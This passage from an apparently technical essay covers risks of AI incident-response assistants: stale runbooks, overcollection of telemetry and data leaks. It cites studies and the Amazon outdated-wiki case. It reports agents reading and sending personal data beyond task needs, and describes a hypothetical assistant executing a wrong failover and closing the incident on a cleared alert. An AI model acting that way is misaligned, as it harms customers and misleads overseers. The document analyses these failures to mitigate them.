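When the prompt didn't say how to treat the document, P was 30% for a Llama model and 37% for a Qwen model, on about fifty questions each. Telling the models to follow the document raised P to 66% and 75%. P was lowest on software questions, but still 17% to 35% across four open models told to follow the document. When the document was up to date, the models followed it in 97% to 100% of trials, so they can use retrieved text, but they are bad at judging when not to trust it.

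Using a stronger model does not reliably protect against outdated documents. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced, answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly without a document, but changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when given a single outdated one.

Runbook assistants are designed to follow runbooks. The AWS team's prompt told its assistant to consult the runbook before using other tools. Microsoft's StepFly, which carries out troubleshooting guides, goes further and confines each agent to one step at a time. This helps when the guide is right, because it stops an agent from skipping or inventing steps, but it also leaves the agent less room to depart from a step that is wrong.

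Ahmed and colleagues' percentages don't apply directly to incidents, because the models they tested had learned the right answers in training. No public model has learned what orders-db-2 is for. An assistant can get this information only from the live system, so a test that puts old and new information in the context together is more relevant.

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, ran such a test on 74 questions. Each time, the model received four numbered statements and an explanation that higher numbers replace lower ones. When the four were the current fact and three unrelated statements, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen3-14B both scored 100%. Replacing one unrelated statement with the obsolete version of the fact cut their accuracy to 44.6% and 87.8%, respectively. In all 50 wrong answers, the model had chosen the obsolete fact.

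When Poikarayil and colleagues increased the retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32%, even though the current fact was always present. An assistant that reads an outdated runbook and then the database inventory also has both an old fact and the current one in its context, usually among thousands of other lines.

The effect may be smaller in practice. Both models are small, and the larger one did much better. The facts are also artificial, such as a "newer" statement that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. The models often knew the obsolete answer from training, so they may have preferred it because it was familiar. Poikarayil and colleagues say that their design can't show whether familiarity was the cause. A model wouldn't know orders-db-2 from training, so it would have no such preference.

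A capable model can probably use a line in a runbook such as "valid until the March migration", but a line such as "written in August 2025" helps it little. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 of their cases and showed models the same old document with two different evaluation dates, one before the advice changed and one after. The models adjusted only slightly. When the prompt also stated when the document had stopped applying, Qwen-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. Llama-70B did so in 47 cases when the limit was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less.

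### The chance that an old runbook is still correct

A simple model gives a feel for how fast runbooks decay. Let r be the number of changes a month to anything the runbook depends on, p the probability that one such change makes the runbook wrong, and t the number of months since someone last confirmed that it works. The runbook survives each change with probability 1 − p, so it survives r·t changes with probability (1 − p)^(r·t). For small p, this is very close to

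P(still correct) = exp(−r·p·t)

Suppose the systems behind the checkout runbook change four times a month, and each change has a probability p = 0.02 of making the runbook wrong. After 14 months and 56 changes, the chance that the runbook is still correct is exp(−4 × 0.02 × 14) = exp(−1.12), or about 0.33. These inputs are invented, as are those for the other two runbooks below, which also use p = 0.02.

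| Runbook | Changes a month (r) | Age in months (t) | Chance it is still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout connection failures | 4 | 14 | 0.33 |
| Monthly invoice export | 0.5 | 14 | 0.87 |
| Recommendation service | 20 | 2 | 0.45 |

The two-month-old runbook is less likely to be correct than the 14-month-old one for invoices. Age predicts errors poorly because it is only one of three factors, and the other two can differ widely between services. A page's "last edited" date is a poor measure even of age, because correcting a spelling mistake resets it without anyone testing the procedure, while an engineer can follow every step successfully without changing it.

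The model's curve should start below 1 because some runbooks are wrong from the first day. The model also doesn't account for one change breaking many runbooks at once, as when a database migration breaks forty of them.

A team can estimate r·p without knowing r or p separately. If it tests 30 runbooks that were all correct a year ago and 18 still work, then r·p = −ln(0.6)/12, or about 0.04 a month. The sample is small, but the estimate would be better than a guess.

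### What the failover to orders-db-2 would do

Suppose the checkout assistant can write to production and the runbook is the only procedure it finds. At 14:05 the assistant switches checkout-prod-eu to orders-db-2. The service opens new connections, free connections are available for requests again, and the error rate drops from 12% to almost zero. The alert clears at 14:07. An assistant that treats a cleared alert as success would now close the incident.

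Suppose the reporting copy runs 20 minutes behind the live orders. A customer who paid at 13:55 can't find her order and may well buy the same thing again. If the team configured the copy to refuse writes, nobody can complete a purchase, and a new alert fires within a minute or so. If the copy accepts writes, new orders go into a database that the warehouse doesn't read, and at five orders a second, 18,000 of them accumulate there in an hour.

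The second case is worse because nothing looks broken. By the time somebody notices, each database holds orders that the other lacks, and switching back means merging the two sets of orders by hand. The faulty release is still running, so it will probably exhaust the new connection pool too.

The assistant could have avoided all this with read access. The list of recent deployments pointed to the release, and one query for the role and delay of orders-db-2 would have ruled out the failover. The old runbook gave the assistant a plausible reason to skip both checks.

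### Amazon's outdated wiki

Amazon has confirmed one incident of this general kind. In March 2026, its retail organisation reviewed several recent failures of its website and app. Amazon said one involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The company says it has fixed the issue and updated its internal guidance.

The statement leaves out what the engineer was trying to do, which tool gave the advice and what broke, so the case may not have happened during incident response. It still shows that an AI tool can give advice based on outdated documentation and that a person can act on it in production. Why the engineer believed the advice is a question about human approval.

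Amazon published the statement to rebut the Financial Times. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, the newspaper described four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing account details and prices. The newspaper had also seen the internal document both before and after someone removed the reference to "GenAI-assisted changes". Staff had written the document for this review, and it described a pattern going back to the third quarter. Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* adds that the briefing note reportedly mentioned incidents with a "high blast radius".

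Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. Even in the wiki case, it called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed systems that let a user error spread too far. It denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools. Roytburg also cites internal documents obtained by CNBC, in which the executive Dave Treadwell wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

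Parts of the newspaper's and Amazon's accounts conflict less than they seem to. A change that an engineer makes on an AI tool's advice is AI-assisted even if it contains no AI-written code. The pattern the newspaper describes also covers months, while Amazon's denial covers the incidents under review. They still disagree about how many of the earlier failures were related to AI, and neither has published the incident reports that would settle it.

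Amazon did not say in its statement which incident involved the old wiki, so nothing public confirms that it was the six-hour outage. The headline of Roytburg's article nevertheless links the wiki to the website crash.

As in the Kiro case, tighter limits would have reduced the damage, but the engineer would presumably not have made that mistake without the AI tool's advice.

### What studies of real runbooks found

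Most of the data on runbook quality comes from Microsoft, which had more than 50,000 troubleshooting guides in 2022. *AutoTSG* (Shetty, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) sorted 428 comments that engineers had left on 394 of these guides. The largest group, 32.24%, was about missing information. Another 13.32% were about broken links, 11.21% about incorrect content, and 6.54% about outdated content.

The last figure probably understates staleness. An engineer who finds during an incident that a step doesn't work usually can't tell whether it ever did, and many broken links must have worked once. The three groups add up to 31%, so staleness could account for anywhere between 6.5% and 31% of complaints. These percentages don't show what share of guides are stale. Engineers gave a thumbs-down with 367 of the 428 comments, and satisfied readers had little reason to write.

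*StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 92 heavily used guides from nine Microsoft teams. Two annotators read each guide line by line. Of the defects they found, 37.4% were unclear or imprecise instructions and 27.2% were problems with database queries, most often values such as time ranges written directly into the query. Another 20.4% concerned missing or unexplained data, 9.9% presentation, and 5.1% the order of steps.

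None of these categories covers staleness, which is understandable, since a reader can't tell from the text alone whether orders-db-2 is still a standby. The checkout runbook might well pass such a review because it names one database and gives one clear command. That clarity also makes it easier for an assistant to carry out the wrong step.

StepFly succeeded about 94% of the time with GPT-4.1 on 15 guides and 80 real incidents, after experienced engineers had thoroughly revised the guides. This is good evidence that a model can follow a well-kept guide, but it doesn't show what happens with a neglected one. Mao and colleagues concluded that most of the guides, as they stood, were not ready for automation.

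Runbooks seem worth keeping. Shetty and colleagues found that serious incidents took about 13 hours to mitigate on average if an engineer had opened a linked guide, and about 19 hours otherwise. (For the most severe incidents alone, they give 36 hours with a guide and 2 without but describe the opposite pattern, so the two numbers look swapped.) *FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap, with incidents that had a guide mitigated 2.3 times faster.

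Neither comparison shows that guides caused the difference. Teams write guides for failures that recur, and engineers already know how to fix many of those. A new kind of failure has no guide and would take longer anyway. Engineers may also link a guide only after recognising the problem, which is often the hard part. A fair test would assign guides at random to similar incidents, or at least compare incidents of the same type before and after someone wrote the guide. The FixItFlow comparison covers only the two highest severity levels, and Unnikrishnan and colleagues give no number of incidents.

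The 2.3 figure also appears to cover incidents with any linked guide, so it is weak evidence about the guides that FixItFlow writes from old incidents using a language model. Of 26 engineers who reviewed the results, 42.3% rated their accuracy positively. Thirteen also answered a question about adopting the new guide. Their mean answer was 0.23, apparently with 1 for yes and 0 for no, which implies that only three said yes. FixItFlow includes a command only if an engineer typed exactly the same characters in a past incident. This is a sensible guard against invented commands, but it doesn't catch stale ones. The failover to orders-db-2 would pass because an engineer typed it last year.

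The AWS deployment gives the closest look at how runbooks change in use. For 17 weeks, an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 commented on all 232 tickets that came in to a team of eight on-call engineers. In the second half of the study, another agent compared the assistant's first advice on each closed ticket with what had solved the problem. It then suggested changes to the runbook, which the engineers wrote and reviewed themselves.

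A later analysis, *Operational Runbooks as Living Documents* (D'Antonio, Xie and Guo, 2026), found that the collection had grown from 57 to 78 documents through 28 reviewed changes. The use of vague words such as "may" and "likely" rose by 9.7% relative to the length of the text, while the share of verbs that give a direct order fell by 23.2%. The earlier paper's tables list 49 changes and 80 files at the end, and neither paper explains the difference.

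D'Antonio and colleagues rightly warn against reading these numbers as a measure of quality, so we can't conclude from them that the runbooks got worse. "Orders-db-2 may be a reporting copy, so check its role first" scores as vaguer than "Fail over to orders-db-2", which contains no vague words, but it is much safer. The study also had no control group, so it can't show that the assistant caused any of the changes.

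### Testing the remedies

The simplest remedy is an expiry date, after which the assistant may not use a runbook until someone has confirmed it. Under the decay model with the invented checkout values, each runbook must be checked every 1.3 months to stay at least 90% likely to be correct. For 78 documents, that is about 60 checks a month, while the AWS team made between 7 and 13 changes a month, depending on which count is right. A check takes less work than a change, but teams are still unlikely to do that many. Most would choose a longer period and accept more errors, or confirm runbooks without testing them.

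A fixed expiry period also wastes effort on services that rarely change and comes too late for those that change often. It is better to tie expiry to changes. If each runbook lists the resources it depends on, the change to orders-db-2 can trigger a review of every page that mentions it. Even a text search for the name would have found the checkout runbook. The reviewer can then mark the old step as withdrawn from a given date, which is the kind of explicit limit that the large models in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment used well. This works only for dependencies that someone has listed or named, so the search would miss a runbook that refers only to "the standby database".

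Age-weighted ranking needs no work from the team. The software lowers the score of old text, for example with the formula in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025):

score = α · cos(q, d) + (1 − α) · 0.5^(age/h)

Here α is the weight given to similarity, and h is the half-life of the freshness bonus. The defaults are α = 0.7 and h = 14 days. At 14 months, the checkout runbook has no freshness bonus left and scores 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.63. A week-old note about a different database problem, with a similarity of 0.65, scores 0.46 + 0.21 = 0.67 and ranks above it. That happens to help here because the checkout runbook is wrong, but the formula would lower the invoice runbook's rank in the same way, even though that runbook is probably still right.

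A longer half-life would suit runbooks better. The checkout values imply a half-life of about nine months, but the invoice runbook would need one of almost six years. A more basic problem is that this kind of decay function takes only age as input, as the formal definition in *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO* (2026) shows, so it can't distinguish an old page that is still true from one that isn't.

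Ahmed and colleagues tested a ranking that combined similarity with recency. When the dates were accurate, it reduced the rate at which outdated text overturned correct answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The gain was small without dates, and wrong dates could push outdated text to the top. Each search in that test had one current document to find, but the checkout team never wrote a new runbook, so the ranking has no current version to promote.

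Preconditions address the error directly. The author attaches to each risky step the facts that must hold for it to be safe, and ordinary software checks them against the live system just before the step runs:

```
step:      fail over to orders-db-2
require:   role of orders-db-2 is "standby"
require:   orders-db-2 is less than 5 seconds behind
otherwise: stop and call the on-call engineer
```

The reporting copy fails both conditions, so the age of the page no longer matters. If such checks catch nine in ten stale steps (again an invented figure), the chance that the assistant carries out a stale step from the checkout runbook falls from 67% to about 7%.

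Preconditions look like the best of the remedies, but the evidence is indirect because none of these studies tested them on stale runbooks. Someone has to think of the right condition, and the runbook's author may not have foreseen that orders-db-2 would change roles. Checks also go stale, for instance when someone renames the metric for replication delay, so the software must treat a check that fails to run as a refusal. During a large outage the monitoring may be down too, and every check will then block the action just when the team most needs a failover. Engineers therefore need a way to override the checks.

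Rehearsing the runbook in a test environment is a weaker substitute. Shetty and colleagues proposed turning guides into executable workflows, partly so that teams could test them automatically, as they do with code. These tests would catch renamed services and changed flags. They would probably miss the problem with orders-db-2, because checkout-staging-eu has its own databases, and nobody turned its version of orders-db-2 into a reporting copy.

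Revising runbooks after each incident, as the AWS team did, fixes the pages people use, but the pages that most need attention may be ones nobody has opened for a year. In Shetty and colleagues' data, about half of the guides in use were used for only one incident in four months. The AWS team also made fewer revisions per ticket in its busiest weeks, when it presumably had the most to learn.

Comparing advice with outcomes can also miss a stale runbook. If an engineer follows the old runbook, fails over to orders-db-2 and closes the ticket when the alert clears, the advice matches the resolution and the ticket appears to be another successful failover. Waiting a day or two before the comparison would give complaints about missing orders time to reach the ticket.

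A person still needs to review the agent's suggested revisions, because the agent can introduce new errors. In one case, a reviewer caught a proposed step to check a log file that did not exist in that service. The agent had apparently generalised from another service's runbook.

The AWS team's process also mostly added text. D'Antonio and Xie write that an agent could ideally find obsolete advice too, but they did not build this. Poikarayil and colleagues' results suggest that adding a correction while the old instruction stays in the index is risky, because the model may receive both and follow the wrong one. For checkout, the team would have to remove the failover step from the runbook, the onboarding guide and the searchable copies of old tickets, or label it as withdrawn in each. It can keep the original tickets in an archive that the assistant doesn't search.

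## Collecting more telemetry than the incident needs

Overcollection means reading or storing more telemetry than a diagnosis needs. For example, the assistant might request an hour of logs from checkout-prod-eu when a few hundred lines would be enough. It can also turn on debug logging, which makes a service record much more detail about each request, and leave it on after the incident. Overcollection can happen even when the assistant makes no mistake. If the company records the assistant's sessions in full, it stores a second copy of every log line the model reads.

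Even a read-only assistant can collect more telemetry than it needs, and a successful repair doesn't reveal this. If an assistant reads 72,000 customer requests and then correctly rolls back the release, the alert clears and nobody has a reason to check what it read.

### How large an hour of logs is

Checkout-prod-eu writes 2,000 log lines a second, of which about 240 record errors. *Causely* (2026), a benchmark study by a vendor, reports that current frontier models can read about 1 million tokens at once. At 50 tokens a line, the full log reaches that limit in about 10 seconds and the error lines alone reach it in about 83 seconds, so even a request for two minutes of errors is too large.

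| Query | Size of the result | Tokens | Compared with a 1-million-token context |
|---|---|---|---|
| All EU logs for one hour | 7.2 million lines | 360 million | 360 times too large |
| EU errors for five minutes | 72,000 lines | 3.6 million | 3.6 times too large |
| A sample of EU errors | 200 lines | 10,000 | 1% |
| Error counts by region and version | About 20 rows | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Real systems produce similar volumes. Garcia-Hernandez, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Log-Insight* that half an hour of an incident in a Huawei deployment can generate more than two million log lines. That is about 26,000 times the text that Huawei's model service accepts in one request.

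The model will therefore never receive a full hour of logs. If the log tool cuts its output at 5,000 lines, an assistant that requests an hour receives two and a half seconds of traffic, possibly from before the deployment. A narrower query would then have given it more useful evidence.

### Why assistants ask for too much

Tool design is part of the cause. A log search may cover the past hour and return every field unless the caller asks for less, and many tools can only return whole records. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked an agent to email a payment date and amount to an auditor. The file tool returned the full transaction record, and the agent sent the card number and security code along with the rest. In tests built from 6,675 real tools, 57.07% of the possible chains of tool calls passed on data that the task didn't need. This figure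 measures data sent rather than data read, but an agent has to collect excess data before it can send it.

Agents often make a broad request even when a narrow one is available, so better tools alone don't solve the problem. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han et al., 2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 office and personal-assistant tasks, none involving an attacker. For each task, the researchers decided in advance which data was necessary and confirmed that an agent could finish without reading anything else. In one task, an agent needed two of a patient's laboratory values. The database tool accepted either field names or an asterisk for all fields. The agent used the asterisk, which also returned the patient's national identity number and home address. In another task, an agent that was asked for today's vital signs loaded the patient's full history.

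The ten agents read sensitive data they didn't need in 6.77% to 51.95% of cases, depending on the model. The lowest rate came from a small Llama model that completed only 54% of its tasks, and the highest from Claude Sonnet 4, which completed the most. Agents that completed more tasks also tended to overcollect more often (a rank correlation of 0.818), although GPT-5.1 had a high completion rate and a fairly low overcollection rate of 20.56%. All these models have newer successors, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

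Read access is usually wide as well. Operators can't predict which service will fail, and a read command can't break anything, so giving the assistant access to every service's logs seems harmless. The model isn't penalised for retrieving long results, so it has no incentive to keep them short. The team may not see the added cost. *Causely* points out that under a flat-rate subscription, an agent that uses 319,000 tokens per investigation produces the same invoice as one that uses 110,000.

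Telling the model to respect privacy helps only partly. When Zhang and colleagues added an instruction that listed the protected kinds of data, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 48.22% to 36.47% and GPT-5.1's from 20.56% to 11.77%. The rate stayed above half its original level for all five agents they tested this way. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) found a similar pattern in the data that agents send to tools. On 20 everyday tasks, 81% to 88% of calls by three older models contained unneeded personal data, and 36% to 76% still did after explicit privacy instructions.

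### What extra lines do to a diagnosis

People often worry that a model will overlook a relevant line in the middle of a long context. Tests that insert a fact into ordinary text and ask the model for it give mixed results. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 retrieved the fact almost perfectly at every position. GPT-5 mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% when the fact was exactly halfway through, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell to nearly 50% on questions that required an inference from the middle of the text. *Context Discipline and Performance Correlation* (2026) found no loss of accuracy at up to 15,000 words, even with older open models.

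These tests are easier than an incident in one respect, because the question tells the model what to look for. An assistant reading checkout's logs doesn't know in advance which line matters, and many irrelevant lines look like symptoms. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) measured this problem on Bank, a dataset of failures. The component at fault was among the flagged candidates in 99% of incident windows, but it had the highest anomaly score in only 8%. The detector also flagged the memory-cleanup logs of four servers in 82% to 87% of windows that contained no fault.

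An assistant that collects every anomaly from such a system will almost certainly collect the right one, along with many meaningless ones. The proposed remedy is to tell the model how often each signal looks abnormal on a normal day. This requires more telemetry, because someone has to analyse normal days too, but the model's input grows by only one number per signal.

Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues give the clearest comparison on production logs. They scored each method by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1/rank of the correct cause over all runs. A method scores 1 if it always lists the correct cause first and 0.5 if it always lists it second.

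| Rows in the log collection | Random raw lines | Log-Insight's selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1,325 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 100,000 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 3,540,000 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

Random lines worked almost as well on the small collection and failed on the large ones. The model service accepted at most 46,000 characters per request, so the gap reflects which lines the model received rather than how much text. The comparison covers only three log collections, and the researchers were testing their own system.

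How an assistant interprets telemetry can matter more than how much it collects. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) gave GPT-5.2 the same precomputed anomalies in every run and changed only the written rules for reading them. The share of fully correct answers rose from 14.1% without rules to 35.9% with rules derived from failures in a sister deployment of the same system. Building those rules required the correct answers for the sister deployment, so a team would need a well-documented history of incidents to do the same.

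These results support selecting telemetry carefully more strongly than they support simply keeping the context short. A strong model can probably handle a few thousand irrelevant lines if the relevant ones are present, but no model can use a line that a random cut removed.

### Cost, delay and load during an outage

Processing more logs costs money, though seldom enough to matter during a serious outage. *Causely* projects $7.30 per investigation for a company with 200 services, or about $3,650 a month for 500 investigations. A shop with 240 failed requests a second would willingly pay $7.30 for a faster diagnosis. The projection is unlikely to be too low, because the vendor sells a way to reduce this cost and benefits from a high estimate.

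Delay is the more serious problem, because every extra minute means another 14,400 failed checkout requests. In *Context Discipline and Performance Correlation*, lengthening the context to 15,000 words raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's response time by about 720%. Newer models run on faster systems but still have to process the whole text before they answer.

*SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) tested 14 models on 90 incidents averaging 56,000 synthetic log lines each. The frontier models wrote useful incident summaries but were expensive and slow. Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of cost, so each doubling of cost came with about the same small improvement. This trend compares different models, so it doesn't show how much one model gains by reading more logs.

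Broad queries also put load on the monitoring system just when engineers are using it most. An hour of logs takes roughly twelve times as much scanning as five minutes, and an assistant can issue several such queries in parallel. If the log store shares a network or disks with the failing service, the queries may even slow the recovery. None of the studies discussed here measured this load, so its importance is hard to judge. A time limit on each query and a separate quota for the assistant are simple precautions that keep the engineers' dashboards responsive.

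### Personal data

Checkout's logs contain parts of customers' requests, such as names, delivery addresses and email addresses. None of these are needed for the diagnosis, because an exhausted connection pool makes requests fail in the same way regardless of who sends them.

Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary in relation to the purposes" of the processing. Article 4(2) counts retrieval and consultation as processing, so the rule applies as soon as the assistant reads a log line containing personal data, even if nobody stores the result. The rule doesn't set a maximum number of lines. A wide search can be lawful if the diagnosis requires it, but a team would struggle to justify retrieving 72,000 email addresses to find a faulty release.

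The log tool can replace each personal identifier with a random code before passing the line to the model. If the same customer always gets the same code, the assistant can still count how many customers the fault affects, or detect that all the failures come from one account. Masking by pattern works well for email addresses and card numbers but less well for free text, such as a delivery note that mentions a hospital ward. Excess data in the context can also reach the model's provider or end up in a report.

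### When a narrow search misses the cause

If the payment service is at fault, the assistant may not find out why payments are slow by reading only checkout's errors. Gopal and Krishnan found that one agent often failed to examine all the available files and tended to choose the first anomaly it detected. They also warn that reducing the data can discard evidence. A narrow limit on telemetry could make such an agent's diagnoses worse.

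The privacy benchmarks understate this problem because their tasks have a known answer. Zhang and colleagues count data as unnecessary if it is useful only for confirmation or extra context, but a good diagnosis depends on both. An engineer who checks the payment service and finds it healthy has learned something, even if the data looks irrelevant in hindsight. *OverAct* (2026) asked people whether they would have wanted the extra tool calls that agents made in 100 episodes. They judged 71.2% unwanted and 11.8% wanted. The unwanted share was lowest for vague requests, and an incident request such as "Checkout EU, error rate 12%" is vague.

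A natural compromise is to start narrow and widen the search in recorded stages. Bilal and colleagues similarly recommend a small number of queries chosen to separate the possible explanations, and budgets that depend on the assistant's level of autonomy. But starting narrow has a weakness. Let m be the share of incidents whose cause lies outside the first search, and s the chance that the assistant settles on a wrong explanation there and never widens it. Then

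share of incidents missed = m · s

If m is 30% and s is 40% (both figures are invented), the assistant misses 12% of causes, no matter how many further stages the policy allows. Staging reduces the amount of data collected but doesn't lower s, which may be high for an agent like the one Gopal and Krishnan observed.

The assistant can check many services without reading much data from each. Error counts for 50 services before and after a deployment come to 100 numbers, which take up a few thousand tokens at most and contain no personal data. Software can supply these counts at the start of every incident, so the assistant gets them whether or not it would have asked.

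| Stage | What the assistant can read | What opens the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Error counts for all services, by region and version | The alert |
| 2 | 200 masked error lines from checkout-prod-eu | The counts point to checkout |
| 3 | Masked samples from the orders database and the payment service | Stage 2 leaves more than one explanation |
| 4 | Unmasked lines or complete logs | An engineer agrees |

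The first three stages should open automatically, because waiting for a person delays the response too much during an outage. Recording a reason for each step is mainly useful for review after the incident. It does little to restrain the assistant, since a model can always write a plausible reason. If stage 3 changed the diagnosis in only one of the last forty incidents, the team can tighten the conditions for opening it. If engineers keep having to open stage 4, the earlier stages are too narrow.

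None of the studies compared a staged search with a broad one. Counts can also miss faults that produce no errors, such as slow responses or wrong prices. The first stage should therefore include response times and a few business figures, such as completed orders per minute.

### Filtering and counting before the model reads

The log store can do most of the data reduction. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) makes "filter before analysis" its first design principle, on the grounds that models are slow on large volumes of raw logs and perform poorly on noisy data. Log-Insight reduces up to three million log lines to between 7,000 and 20,000 characters before the model writes its diagnosis.

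The software first draws 10,000 random lines to learn the format of the logs. It then takes a second sample weighted towards errors. To keep frequent messages from crowding out rare ones, it masks the variable parts of each line and samples across the distinct patterns that remain. For each field, it calculates the entropy, a measure of how varied the values are:

H = −Σ P(v) log₂ P(v)

A request ID is different on every line, so its entropy is high and the software keeps only one example. An error code takes a few values, has low entropy and stays in full. (The actual cut-off uses the number of distinct values.) Finally, the software looks for values that are more common among errors than among successes. It flags a value v if

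P(v | error) > 0.01 and P(v | error) / P(v | success) > 3

with a small constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. In one Huawei incident, a single version of the client software accounted for 26.5% of errors and no successes.

This comparison depends on the time window. Suppose the checkout team deployed the new release ten minutes ago, and every EU request now goes through it. Over the last five minutes, the new release accounts for all the errors and successes, so the ratio is 1 and the software flags nothing. Over the past hour, it still accounts for all the errors but only about 1.06 million of 7.06 million successes, or 15%, so the ratio is 6.7 and the software flags it. A full hour of logs helps the diagnosis here, as long as the software does the counting and the model reads only the result.

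A plain random sample is riskier. The chance that 200 lines include at least one example of a message that makes up a share f of the logs is

1 − (1 − f)^200

A random sample of about 200 lines from the 72,000 errors has an 87% chance of including a message that appears on 1% of lines. For a message on 0.1% of lines, the chance falls to 18%, even though 72 of the errors contain it. Sampling by pattern reduces this problem, but Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues concede that their method may still miss messages rarer than 0.1%. Over 110 runs on 11 past incidents, the method listed the correct cause among its first three hypotheses more than 90% of the time and missed it entirely in four runs. Two of those misses occurred in a log with 398 columns, where descriptions of the columns used up the space meant for the evidence.

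Simpler filters can remove important information without anyone noticing. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes a team that cut its log context by about 80% by keeping only each entry's timestamp and message. If checkout's logs record the region and version in separate fields, the same filter would delete what identifies the rollback target. *Scalable and Efficient Large-Scale Log Analysis with LLMs* (2025) reports reducing 425,000 lines from a financial application by 99.9%, partly by ignoring routine information messages in the initial diagnosis. But a new release might well report its connection limit in one of those messages at startup.

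*LogSieve* (2026) tested whether filtering software build logs changed a model's answers. With 40% of the tokens removed, GPT-4o gave the same classification as it did on the full logs in 16 of 20 cases. The test didn't measure whether the four changed answers were better or worse, but it suggests that even moderate filtering can affect the model's conclusion.

Letting the model write its own counting queries is more flexible but introduces another kind of error. In *LogCopilot* (2026), a model translated questions into queries for Loki, a common log store. In one failure, it found the right log messages and variables but combined them in a way that didn't match how Loki organises data or what its counting functions do. A wrong count is harder to notice than a wrong sample because the result is a single plausible number. Engineers can write and test the twenty or so queries that most incidents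 need, and have the assistant choose from those before writing its own.

### Extra logging that outlives the incident

Switching on debug logging is a change to production, so a read-only assistant can only recommend it. It can be the right decision if the existing logs don't explain the fault. But once the alert clears and the assistant's session ends, everyone may forget to turn the logging off.

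If debug mode writes 20 lines per request instead of one, checkout-prod-eu produces 40,000 lines a second. If someone forgets to turn it off for a week, that adds up to 24 billion lines, compared with 1.2 billion normally. Debug lines also tend to contain more personal data, since developers often use them to print whole requests. The extra logging puts more load on a service that is already failing.

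The platform should therefore put a time limit on the change, for example 30 minutes, and then restore the old setting itself. Telling the assistant to clean up afterwards is less reliable, because the session may crash or run out of tokens first. The team can also limit debug logging to one copy of the service or 1% of requests, which is usually enough to investigate a fault that affects 12% of requests. None of the studies above measured how often teams or assistants leave such logging on.

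### Session records

Recording what the assistant does helps engineers find out which evidence led to a wrong-target action, since they can't rely on the model's own explanation. The easiest method is to save everything, but this stores the same data many times because each model call normally includes the whole context so far. If the recording tool saves each call in full, 200 log lines that the assistant retrieves at step 3 of a 68-step session appear in all 65 later calls. Any customer data in those lines is then kept in a store that may have more readers than the original logs and no deletion date.

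*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes a leaner record that holds, for each step, the time, the action, the permission used, and identifiers and hashes of the data involved. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. Full text goes into a separate encrypted or access-controlled store, and the record only points to it. For checkout, the entry for a log search could hold the query, the time range, the number of lines returned and a hash of the result. An investigator with access to the logs can rerun the query and use the hash to confirm that the assistant saw the same lines.

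An ordinary hash of an email address gives little protection, because anyone can hash a list of likely addresses and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which can't be computed without a secret key. While the company holds the key, it can still link the hashes to people, so it should treat the hashes as personal data.

Pointers also stop working when the logs expire. If the log store keeps data for 30 days and a customer complains after 45, the record shows which query the assistant ran but not what the query returned. The team can mask the few lines that supported the diagnosis, copy them into the incident report, and let the rest expire. Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR allows a company to keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires, but sets no fixed period. A routine incident might justify 30 days, while one that led to a wrong repair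 or a legal claim could justify much longer.

Long-term memory makes incident data harder to delete. If the assistant saves lessons from one incident for the next, Shah and Kathrotia want the company to keep the session text behind each lesson for as long as the lesson exists, so that investigators can trace it. Customers' log lines could then stay in storage for years because of a single lesson. The team can avoid this by removing personal data before the assistant saves anything, or by having an engineer rewrite the lesson as a runbook entry and deleting the session on schedule.

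## Sending incident data to people or systems that should not have it

Incident data leaks when it reaches a person, company or system not entitled to it. Most telemetry contains something that only a few people should see. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, write that logs routinely carry credentials, internal network addresses, connection strings and user data. A connection string tells a program how to reach a database and often includes the password.

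A company can recover from leaks of some of these kinds of data more easily than others, because it can replace a password within minutes but not a customer's home address.

Collecting more data than it needs gives the assistant more to leak, but even a well-chosen sample of 200 log lines can include a password. The assistant's job is to copy information from places few people can read, such as a log store, to places many people can read, such as a chat channel.

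### The audience rule

Let A(x) be everyone entitled to read an item of data x, and R(d) everyone who can read a destination d. Sending x to d is a leak if

R(d) ⊄ A(x)

An item of incident data leaks when at least one reader of its destination is not entitled to it. Readers include companies and programs, so a model provider counts as one.

If a message combines several items, only people entitled to all of them may read it:

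A(message) ⊆ A(x₁) ∩ A(x₂) ∩ … ∩ A(xₙ)

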